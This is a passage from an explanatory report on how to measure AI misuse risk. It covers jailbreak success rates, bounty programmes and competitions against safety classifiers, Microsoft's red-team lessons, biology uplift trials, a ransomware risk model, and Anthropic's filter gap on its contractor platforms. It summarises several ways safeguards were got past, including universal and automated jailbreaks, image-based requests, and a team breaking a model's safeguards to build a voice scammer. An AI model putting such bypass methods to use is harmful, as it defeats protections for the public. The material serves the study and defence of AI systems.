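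Some of the 160 requests were not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. The original study had reported success rates above 80% for political requests to two OpenAI models, and concluded that the company's ban on political activities was not working. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that the policy allowed.

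Errors by the judge can also create differences between equally safe models. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a study can expect to observe is:

observed rate = (share of real successes that the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures that it mistakes for successes) × (1 − α)

In the paper's example, attacks on two models both succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. But the observed success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge recognises 90% of the successes against one model and counts 30% of the failures as successes, while for the other model the figures are 76% and 16%. A similar problem has occurred in practice. Two automatic judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. Researchers therefore need to report a judge's errors separately for each model and each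 method of attack.

None of this counts against red teaming as a search for existence proofs, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt that use from their criticism.

### From one attempt to a hundred

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports success rates per attempt. In early December 2026, it listed a 1.4% chance that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed, and a 2.9% chance for biological weapons. The rates for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons.

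If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one chemical break of GPT-6.2 Astra in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 76%. For Gemini 4 Neon it would be 99.7%. Gemini would be four times as likely as GPT to break in one attempt but only 1.3 times as likely in 100, so the gap between two models depends on how many attempts the attacker makes.

But attempts are not independent, because the chance of success varies between requests, as it did in CAISI's repeated hijacking tests. The table shows four invented patterns, each with an average success rate of 1.4% for one attempt. In all four, the chance for each request stays the same from one attempt to the next.

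| Share of requests with any chance of success | Chance per attempt for those requests | Share of all requests that succeed within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.4% | 76% |
| Half | 2.8% | 47% |
| One in ten | 14% | 10% |
| 1.4% | 100% | 1.4% |

Under that assumption, 76% is the highest possible figure. A real attacker could do better by learning from each refusal or reusing a method that has already worked. The attacker could also do worse, because the developer may notice dozens of attempts and close the account. An assessor who needs f, the chance that safeguards fail, should therefore ask for results after 1, 10 and 100 actual attempts by the same attacker instead of calculating the later results from the first.

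The definition of an attempt also varies. Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests include attacks that take several turns, while every message from a user counts as an attempt in some figures from its public competitions. If a contestant breaks a model with the tenth message of a conversation, the success rate is 10% per message but 100% per conversation.

Gray Swan has a commercial interest in these figures. As Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, the company helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, so it ranks its own customers. It also benefits if people believe that models need more testing. This does not make the rates wrong, but outsiders would have trouble repeating the measurements because Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data.

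### Three campaigns and what followed them

In January 2025 Anthropic published the results of a bounty programme against its constitutional classifiers, separate models that screen requests to Claude and its answers. To win, a contestant had to find a universal jailbreak, in this case one method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

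The classifiers in that programme were a prototype that refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic revised them and opened the new version to the public for a week in February 2025. 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. Four people passed every level, one using a universal jailbreak and another using a borderline universal one.

A system that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without a measure of how often the system refuses harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines both measures, including a test of whether refusals hold up under common attacks.

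The second campaign, which Gray Swan ran with AISI in the spring of 2025, tested AI agents. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces, and more than 60,000 attempts (3.3%) succeeded. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, though the 3.3% success rate alone could have suggested that they were fairly secure.

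Gray Swan has continued these competitions. According to its tracker, success rates per attempt in a November 2026 challenge ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The tasks and contestants differed from those in 2025, so these rates cannot show whether agents in general have become harder to break since then.

AISI also has its own experts attack models, and reports how long they take. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an institute team member, Davies (2025) reported that the experts had broken every system they tested, but that the time required had grown from 10 minutes to 7 hours between some models released six months apart. Breaking safeguards against biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and models with public weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's scores on capability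 benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, which fits Davies' view that the gains came from engineering work on safeguards and not from smarter models.

Automated attacks have since overcome some of the safeguards that withstood human attackers. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies et al., February 2026) describes the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers.

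### What a campaign without a break is worth

It is tempting to conclude from the public demonstration that Anthropic's clean bounty programme had been worthless. A short calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose that contestants find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, and take the demonstration's one in 3,700 hours as that rate. The chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is then:

e^(−3,000/3,700) ≈ 44%

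Even if the prototype was no stronger than the version that later broke, counting people instead of hours gives a 58% chance of a clean result, because one of the 339 contestants succeeded and the programme had 183 participants. The two results are therefore consistent, and they do not show that the revision weakened the classifiers.

The rule of three gives a more useful reading of the bounty programme. Zero successes in 3,000 hours put the rate below about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. The later result showed that the classifiers could be broken, but it was well within that bound.

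The bound is still weaker than it looks. One person's hours are not independent, as Kaur's argument about adaptive campaigns implies, and contestants who give up after an hour contribute little. Ten people working full time would put in 3,000 hours in less than two months, which a serious criminal group could manage. The bound also applies only to attackers like the contestants, not to an automated attack that nobody had yet invented.

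A campaign may also find no successful attacks because it defines success strictly. In July 2026, Cisco reported that no model it tested fully resisted attempts to get information about biological weapons within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88% (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*). Two days later, the nonprofit FAR.AI announced that two leading models had withstood every attack it ran. Both findings could be true of the same model, because FAR.AI counted an attack as successful only if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in a field. A model that complied with half of them would have passed.

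### Time and money as measures

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from public sources, and tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together. It reported its results as an estimate of how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search.

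| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

A yes-or-no result would have been the same for Grok and Gemini, although one cost almost five times as much to break as the other. Evaluators can also compare the price of breaking a safeguard with the resources of the attackers in a threat model. Almost anyone can afford $58, so a safeguard that costs that much to break hardly lowers f.

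The $14,000 figure is harder to interpret because it partly reflects how much FAR.AI tested. It is a statistical lower bound from a search that found nothing, and a longer search that also found nothing would have given a higher figure for the same model. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which is how human experts usually work. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that the result is not a certificate of safety.

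A single price for a whole model can hide important differences between fields. Grok's price dropped to $24 for cyberattacks alone. Experts had found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3, and Grok 4.5 had none, but across all fields combined, random search found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3. An assessor concerned about pandemics would have seen an improvement, while one looking only at the total would have concluded that the model had become less safe.

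*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures an attacker's effort in computation instead of dollars, and found that within one model the effort varied by a factor of up to about five between kinds of harm. Larger models were much harder to break with computation-heavy attacks that optimise each prompt, but had little extra protection against attacks that use less computation. Some models that looked robust when researchers counted queries did badly when they counted computation, because attacks with the same number of queries can need very different amounts of computation.

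The time and money an attack takes are more useful results than a yes or no, provided that the report specifies who the attacker was. A jailbreak that takes an AISI specialist seven hours might take a beginner months, or no time for someone who finds it finished on a forum. If the first attacker shares the method, everyone else can use it without repeating the work of discovery until the developer fixes the problem. Developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

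The cost of a jailbreak also doesn't measure what the attacker gains. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks, similar to the one security teams use for software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the rating considers how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A cheap jailbreak that produces only rude jokes would then rank below an expensive one that gets the model to help with weapons.

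### Who attacks, and with what access

FAR.AI's experiment shows how much expertise matters when attacks are built from the same components. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those assembled by experts. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The experts mostly did better in the same fields where random search had found weaknesses, so random search could show roughly where a model was weak, but not how weak.

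In a public competition, a small group may make most of the successful attacks. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 red teamers sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, broke a model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Readers who judge the skilled effort in a campaign by its number of participants will therefore overestimate it.

The skills that contestants need have changed too. Kahn reports that the best performer in Gray Swan's first competition, in 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at persuading models to break their rules. Contestants usually broke even the best-defended models within about a day. Attacking an agent now requires much more technical knowledge, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. Part of any fall in success rates could therefore come from a shortage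 of good attackers.

Success rates also depend on what testers are told to count as a violation. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) recommend agreeing on this before testing begins, because the same code can protect a network or break into one. They also advise testing a model as a coding agent that can run what it writes, with security experts judging the result, because a chat reply alone may not show whether the code works. All three work for Scale AI, which also sells testing. On the company's 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, the leading model with public weights produced a violation 44% of the time, while the two best closed models did so less than 1% of the time.

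SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version with the full safeguards refused all requests for help with evading screening. But when OpenAI switched off the separate classifiers, an early version of the model rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. Testers who had seen only the full product would have reported no failures and missed that the early version's refusals depended almost entirely on the classifiers.

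SecureBio had 18 days between getting access and delivering its final report. Other testers have less time, and some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). If a team finds no successful attacks in a few days, that rules out much less than if the same team finds none in a few months.

In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), the same models sometimes responded differently to the same 542 biology prompts on different days. The share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026. A reported success rate should therefore include the test date as well as the model name.

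### Microsoft's lessons from 100 products

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, draw on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team. They advise starting with the harm a product could cause and working backwards to how someone might cause it. The same language model could help with creative writing or summarise patient records, and a failure would matter far more with patient records. For each finding, the team records the system, the person involved, the methods, the weakness and the impact. That person may be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident, so some findings don't involve misuse.

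Knowing what a model can do saves testers effort. A small model may be unable to understand the disguised requests that get past a larger one's safeguards, in which case testing it with them would waste time. But the team found that larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 family generally followed instructions better, which may also make them easier to jailbreak.

Simple methods often worked as well as mathematically optimised ones, or better, and real attackers tend to prefer them. One model that usually refused to produce illegal content had much weaker defences against requests sent as images. In another operation, the team combined several weaknesses in an application to extract private user data. A test of the model alone would have missed this attack. Such a test can also find attacks that other components might stop in the finished product.

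Microsoft built software to automate part of its red teaming because the growing number of products made fully manual testing impractical. Bullwinkel and colleagues still consider human judgement crucial, and they also look for harms that no benchmark covers yet. In one operation, the team investigated whether a model could run scams. The team got past the model's safeguards and connected it to software that converts speech to text and back, which produced a system that could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. This showed that someone could build an automated scammer from available parts. Microsoft would have needed a different kind of study, with human participants, to estimate how many people the system would deceive and how much money they would lose.

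## Human trials, expert estimates and models of harm: putting a size on the risk

Assessors use experiments with people and records of past attacks to estimate the links of the risk chain that red teaming doesn't cover. Where this evidence is lacking, they ask experts. A risk model then combines everything into an estimate of harm.

### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much an AI model helps people with a harmful task, or with a safe task that resembles one. Researchers recruit people similar to the attackers in a threat model and randomly split them into two groups. Both groups attempt the same task with internet access, but only one can also use the AI model. Ideally, the judges don't know who had the model. Random assignment should make the groups about equally skilled and motivated, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model. The usual measure is the risk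 ratio, the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it.

In an early example, published in 2024, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND had small teams plan a large biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. Experts scored the plans for viability, and there was no statistically significant difference between the two groups. RAND called the exercise a red-team study, but it had a comparison group, so it could measure what the models added. The models are now several generations old, and the exercise did not test laboratory work.

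Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested hands-on laboratory work. Earlier public studies of such work were rare, and most were short or had ten participants or fewer. In this trial, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 attempting five tasks without a teacher. Together the tasks represented the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they helped, not whether safeguards would have blocked that help.

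The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

Several other results favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis they had not planned, they pooled the tasks and estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

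Trials on a computer cost less than trials in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had a scientific background and could program, did longer coding tasks, usually one each. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of answers. Success at such questions may also not carry over to the laboratory. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial did not measurably help novices finish the core tasks, even though the leading systems from the same developers had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks.

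### What the null result excludes

This trial does not rule out that the models helped. The confidence interval for the completion rate with models runs from a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. In a companion study, experts and forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, a ratio of 2.25, which lies inside the interval.

The trial showed that the predicted 27% was too high. Four of the 77 people in the model group finished the sequence, so the 95% interval for that group's completion rate has an upper limit of about 13%. This is good evidence that few novices could finish the sequence in eight weeks with mid-2025 models, but weak evidence about how much the models changed their chances.

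Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people succeeded, a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The chance of a non-significant result was therefore 64% if the models doubled the odds, 27% if they tripled them, and about 95% if they had no effect. Taken by itself, the lack of a significant result favours "no effect" over "doubled odds" by only about 1.5 to 1, and over "tripled odds" by about 3.5 to 1.

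By the standard formula, researchers would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The trial already took more than 22,000 participant-hours. A task that more people can finish would require fewer participant-hours, but it may be less like an attack.

An assessor who needs a number for uplift should use the whole interval. Entering a ratio of 1 because the trial "found no effect" would treat one value as established when the trial left a wide range possible.

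### From a laboratory task to an attack

Even a precise result would cover only part of q, the chance that an attempt succeeds. The participants worked in an equipped laboratory with reagents in stock, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. Hong and colleagues also simplified some of the tasks, especially the DNA assembly. An attacker would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and do everything else the trial left out, without getting caught.

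In other respects, a real attacker might face an easier task. The participants had eight weeks and could not ask another person for help or study outside their sessions. Most had no special skill with AI models beyond four hours of training, and 40% of those given a model never uploaded a picture for it to examine. An attacker with a year and a knowledgeable friend could do better than the average participant, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

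The result is also becoming outdated. One explanation for it was tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that text conveys badly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that when SecureBio and RAND reanalysed the participants' conversations with the models, they found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

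If bad advice contributed to the null result, the result is weaker evidence about current models than it seemed when it came out. But better advice removes only one of the obstacles, so the reanalysis does not show that novices would now succeed. Finding out would require running the trial again.

### Building a risk model for cyberattacks

For many threats, nobody can run a trial. Researchers cannot ask a government's best hackers to attack real espionage targets with and without a chatbot, and no trial can test a model that does not exist yet. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, give these reasons for using expert estimates instead. They built nine risk models, each for a different kind of cyberattack.

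They began by combining types of attacker, target and method, and kept the combinations that were realistic, common in the past and likely to become easier with AI. The nine scenarios range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to governments stealing secrets. The most detailed one involves professional gangs of about ten people who attack small companies. A gang breaks in, steals data, encrypts the company's files and demands a ransom.

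They then divided the attack into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. They kept a step only if failing at it would stop the attack. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, each estimated assuming the previous step succeeded.

Next they estimated a baseline, the harm such gangs would do without useful AI. They took the numbers from police cases, security companies' reports and surveys of victims, and had a cybersecurity expert review them. Much of the information they wanted is not public, because gangs do not publish their failures and victims often keep quiet.

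The next step connects an AI model's test scores to the real world. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how likely the gang would be to get through each step of the attack if it had a model that could solve a certain task and all the easier ones. They asked similar questions about the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage. The benchmarks sometimes fit the steps poorly. For ransom negotiations, they had to use Cybench, whose puzzles have almost nothing to do with negotiating.

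Expert elicitation means getting probabilities from experts in a structured way, which is different from eliciting a model's capabilities. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which people make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. For each input, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Murray and colleagues explain in their paper on the method that this format is meant to reduce overconfidence.

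One scenario required 50 such estimates from each expert, and the process takes weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

Finally, a program drew a value for every input from one expert's ranges and multiplied the values to get a total. Repeating this many times produced a distribution of annual harm instead of a single figure. Drawing all the values from the same expert preserves some of the correlation between them, since an expert who expects AI to help with one step may well expect it to help with the next.

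### The ransomware model in numbers

Without AI, Murray and colleagues estimate that ten gangs of this kind each make 200 attempts a year, that 6.4% of the attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim about $0.8 million:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The number of gangs is itself estimated in several steps. The researchers started from about 700 criminals or groups who rent ransomware from its developers, and took 200 of these to be gangs of the right size. They assumed that 40% of the 200 attack small companies, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of this last group break in by the method in the scenario, which leaves nine or ten gangs.

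Estimates of the number of attempts a year were 150 based on working hours, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on the income a gang would need to stay motivated. The final estimate was 200 because the calculation from working hours was trusted most.

The next table shows how much the result changes when one input varies and the others stay at their best guesses. The low and high values are the 5th and 95th percentiles published by Murray and colleagues, and the last column is calculated with their formula.

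| Input | Low | Best guess | High | Annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 | $10m to $410m |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 | $38m to $256m |
| Chance of running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% | $41m to $184m |
| Victim's recovery cost per attack | $0.3m | $0.65m | $1.5m | $58m to $209m |
| Chance of breaking in | 25% | 60% | 90% | $43m to $154m |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% | $37m to $132m |
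| Chance of spreading through the network | 50% | 65% | 80% | $79m to $126m |

The number of gangs matters most, and no test of an AI model can reveal it.

The researchers checked the total against what is known about ransom payments. If everyone in the trade earned as much as the gangs in the model, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million a year. One published figure for 2024 is $813 million. The agreement is reassuring about the total but not about the individual factors multiplied to get it, because twice as many gangs each making half as many attempts would give the same result.

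The table below gives the simulated results for gangs using the best AI available when the researchers ran the model in October 2025. These estimates come from the simulated experts.

| Quantity | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
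| Annual harm | $8.8m | $103m | $1,749m |

The baseline of $102 million is the product of best guesses, while the most likely harm with AI, $103 million, is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. Their similarity therefore does not show that AI made no difference. The worst 5% of the simulated cases alone add at least $87 million to the average. If AI could solve every task in the two benchmarks, the most likely harm would be $196 million and the 95th percentile $2.9 billion.

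The 95th percentile for harm is about 200 times the 5th. The chance of success contributes most to this spread, with a 34-fold range, compared with 16-fold for the number of gangs and 8-fold for attempts. The total is more uncertain than any single step because the uncertainties multiply. Murray and colleagues found that knowing any one of the main factors would still leave much of the variation in total harm unexplained.

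Murray and colleagues' risk model has no separate factor for safeguards. They assumed that attackers can get any help an AI model can give, because jailbreaks for leading models were still available. In the symbols used earlier, they set f, the chance that safeguards fail, to 1. A red-team result about safeguards therefore cannot change the estimate until someone adds that factor, which they suggest doing as safeguards improve. They also left out improvements in companies' defences.

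### How far the experts can be trusted

The human and simulated experts both made estimates for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences compounded, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

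Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the humans did, but all five were the same model playing different experts. They also sometimes predicted less help from an AI that could solve harder tasks, which is inconsistent if the stronger AI can do everything the weaker one can. The direction of the bias may also vary. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on simulated expert panels, cites a study in which simulated ratings correlated moderately with human ones and had a positive bias.

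AI lowered the modelled harm in two of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts explained that current tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline ones. Cutting off the high end of a lopsided range lowers its average, so part of the apparent benefit came from how the simulated experts expressed their uncertainty.

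The human experts' estimates also had problems. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave an estimate a third of its size, and another gave the same answer whatever the AI could do. Experts whose estimates are far from the group's average should usually be less certain, but the correlation between distance from the average and stated uncertainty ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. The experts disagreed more about quantities as the hypothetical AI became more capable, so their estimates were least reliable for the future systems that policymakers most want to know about.

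The biology trial is a rare check on this kind of judgement. The experts and forecasters expected models to more than double the completion rate, and they overestimated the rate even for people without models. This shows that informed people can be wrong about the baseline as well as the uplift, but one trial cannot show that experts usually exaggerate, especially as the cell-growing task turned out easier than expected.

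### One finding, two risks a hundredfold apart

Suppose a red team spends 40 hours getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and the chatbot then gives real help with a ransomware attack. The team can repeat the result. An optimistic assessor and a pessimistic one both accept the finding and use the same formula to estimate the harm the chatbot adds. The finding is invented, and the last column of the table shows which of the other numbers are invented too.

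| Input | Optimist | Pessimist | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year (N) | 2,000 | 20,000 | Best guesses and high ends of the published baseline |
| Chance that the model can supply help that matters (m) | 50% | 50% | Invented |
| Chance that safeguards fail (f) | 5% | 50% | Invented |
| Added chance that the attack succeeds (q − q₀) | 3 points | 3 points | Invented |
| Harm per success (D) | $0.8m | $0.8m | Published baseline |
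| Added harm per year | $1.2m | $120m | Calculated |

The optimist thinks few gangs could repeat 40 hours of expert work before the developer fixes the weakness. The pessimist expects somebody to post the finished method online, where any gang can copy it. The red team's findings are consistent with both views. The optimist and the pessimist also disagree about the number of attempts, which the pessimist estimated by simply multiplying the high estimates of 40 gangs and 500 attempts each.

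If the largest acceptable harm were $10 million a year (another invented number), the optimist would release the chatbot and the pessimist would withhold it. Finding a second, similar jailbreak would not settle their disagreement, because neither doubts that jailbreaks exist. They need to know how fast the developer detects and fixes them, and how often gangs obtain methods that others discovered. A red team could help with the second question by giving beginners whatever is already public and recording how many succeed. The number of attempts would have to come from people who track the gangs.

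If both assessors assumed that safeguards always fail, the optimist's estimate would rise to $24 million and the pessimist's to $240 million. Both estimates would then be above the limit, though the pessimist's would still be ten times the optimist's.

### Whether to put numbers on AI risk

Critics object first that nobody can check the models' results. An insurer can check a flood damage model against records of past floods, but there is no record of AI-enabled catastrophes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts who could not resolve this difficulty. Waiting for enough disasters to test a model would defeat its purpose. Even for ordinary cybercrime, sources disagree about how much damage it does, and databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI helped to exploit them. As more attackers use AI routinely,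 researchers will also lose the baseline of attacks without it.

Assessors can still check parts of a model, as Murray and colleagues did with ransom payments. They can also change the inputs to see whether the conclusions still hold, or compare several models built on different assumptions. Jackson and colleagues recommend these methods but acknowledge that a model can pass these consistency tests and still be wrong about the world.

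Missing scenarios are harder to deal with. Nine kinds of cyberattack are a small part of everything people might do with AI, and Murray and colleagues say that their method cannot handle an entirely new kind of attack. Participants in the workshop suggested that many current risk models in effect give a lower bound on the total risk. If so, a regulator who compares their output with a limit on total risk could approve a system that exceeds the limit. But the estimates for the listed scenarios may be too high, so the output is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

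Adding detail to a model of harm does not necessarily help. Going from five inputs to ten raises the number of pairs that might be correlated from ten to 45. Most current models treat the inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Estimating every correlation would require more guesses from the same few experts.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that a numerical score can give false precision, hiding uncertainty and making different risks look more comparable than they are. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to quantify, and there are no relevant historical data on loss of control over an AI system. Ziosi and colleagues also find little guidance on how to combine test results, usage data, incident reports and uplift trials in one model. They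 still do not recommend stopping at capability tests, which cannot measure risk on their own.

Murray and colleagues agree that nobody should base decisions on their exact figures yet. They publish the figures so that other experts can say which ones are wrong. This is a good reason to use numbers, provided that the ranges and assumptions are reported with them. With numbers, the optimist and the pessimist can see that they disagree about attempts and safeguards. If one had called the risk "low" and the other "high", they might have argued about the red team's finding, which neither disputes.

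Supporters also point to nuclear power and aviation, which moved from verbal to numerical risk assessment over several decades. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large attempt to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system by breaking the failure into smaller events. But engineers can list most of the ways a reactor's parts fail, and the parts stay much the same from year to year. Jackson and colleagues, who were inspired by the 1975 study, stress that general-purpose AI has neither a fixed list of failures nor a stable set of abilities. The precedent therefore supports starting to build models and correcting them, but it does not justify trusting the first results.

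How accurate the estimates must be depends on the decision. To show that a risk is below a limit, an assessor needs a defensible upper bound on the total, which none of these models provides. Choosing between protective measures requires much less accuracy. In the ransomware model, halving the chance that a gang gets through any one step halves the expected harm, whether there is one gang or 40. Two assessors who disagree a hundredfold about the total could therefore agree on which defence to fund, if they expect the gangs to respond to it in the same way.

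## Deployed systems: what use revealed that testing had not

Records of real use can correct both red-team findings and risk estimates, because they can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for or include in a risk model.

### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that these classifiers had not been running on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to its models and judge their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. During that time, about 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models.

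A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging for these people, so no record of suspicious requests reached a reviewer. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Anthropic concedes that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

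Attacking the classifiers could not have revealed this gap. A red team that attacks a filter measures how often requests get through it, but the contractors' requests never reached the filter. Let c be the share of an attacker's requests that take an unfiltered route, and f the failure rate that red teamers measure on the filtered one. The chance that the safeguard fails is then:

c + (1 − c) × f

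Suppose that the filter's measured failure rate, f, is 1 in 1,000 and that the share of requests that bypass it, c, is 2% (both numbers are invented). The overall chance of failure is then 2.1%, about 21 times the measured rate, and even a perfect filter would only reduce it to 2%. An attacker who knows about the unfiltered route will send every request that way, so c becomes 1. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, thezvi (2026) similarly suspects that many people who claim to have beaten the classifiers have bypassed them instead of finding a jailbreak.

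A red team with a broader target could have found the gap, for example by taking a job with a vendor and asking a forbidden question. Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI use has been tested in this broader way by a METR staff member, who spent three weeks attacking it and found several new weaknesses, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Some contractors were red-teaming on the feedback platforms during the gap, but testers often work with models without safeguards, so they may not have seen a harmful answer as a fault.

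Simpler checks might have worked too. Engineers could have tested every route to the model by sending a request that should trigger the filter and confirming that the filter blocked and recorded it. They could also have counted the flags. Anthropic's later review flagged about one transcript for every 111,000 exchanges, so a log with no flags after tens of millions of exchanges should have looked wrong.

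### What the transcript review found

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could search them for misuse. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent during the gap, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have served either legitimate or harmful purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse.

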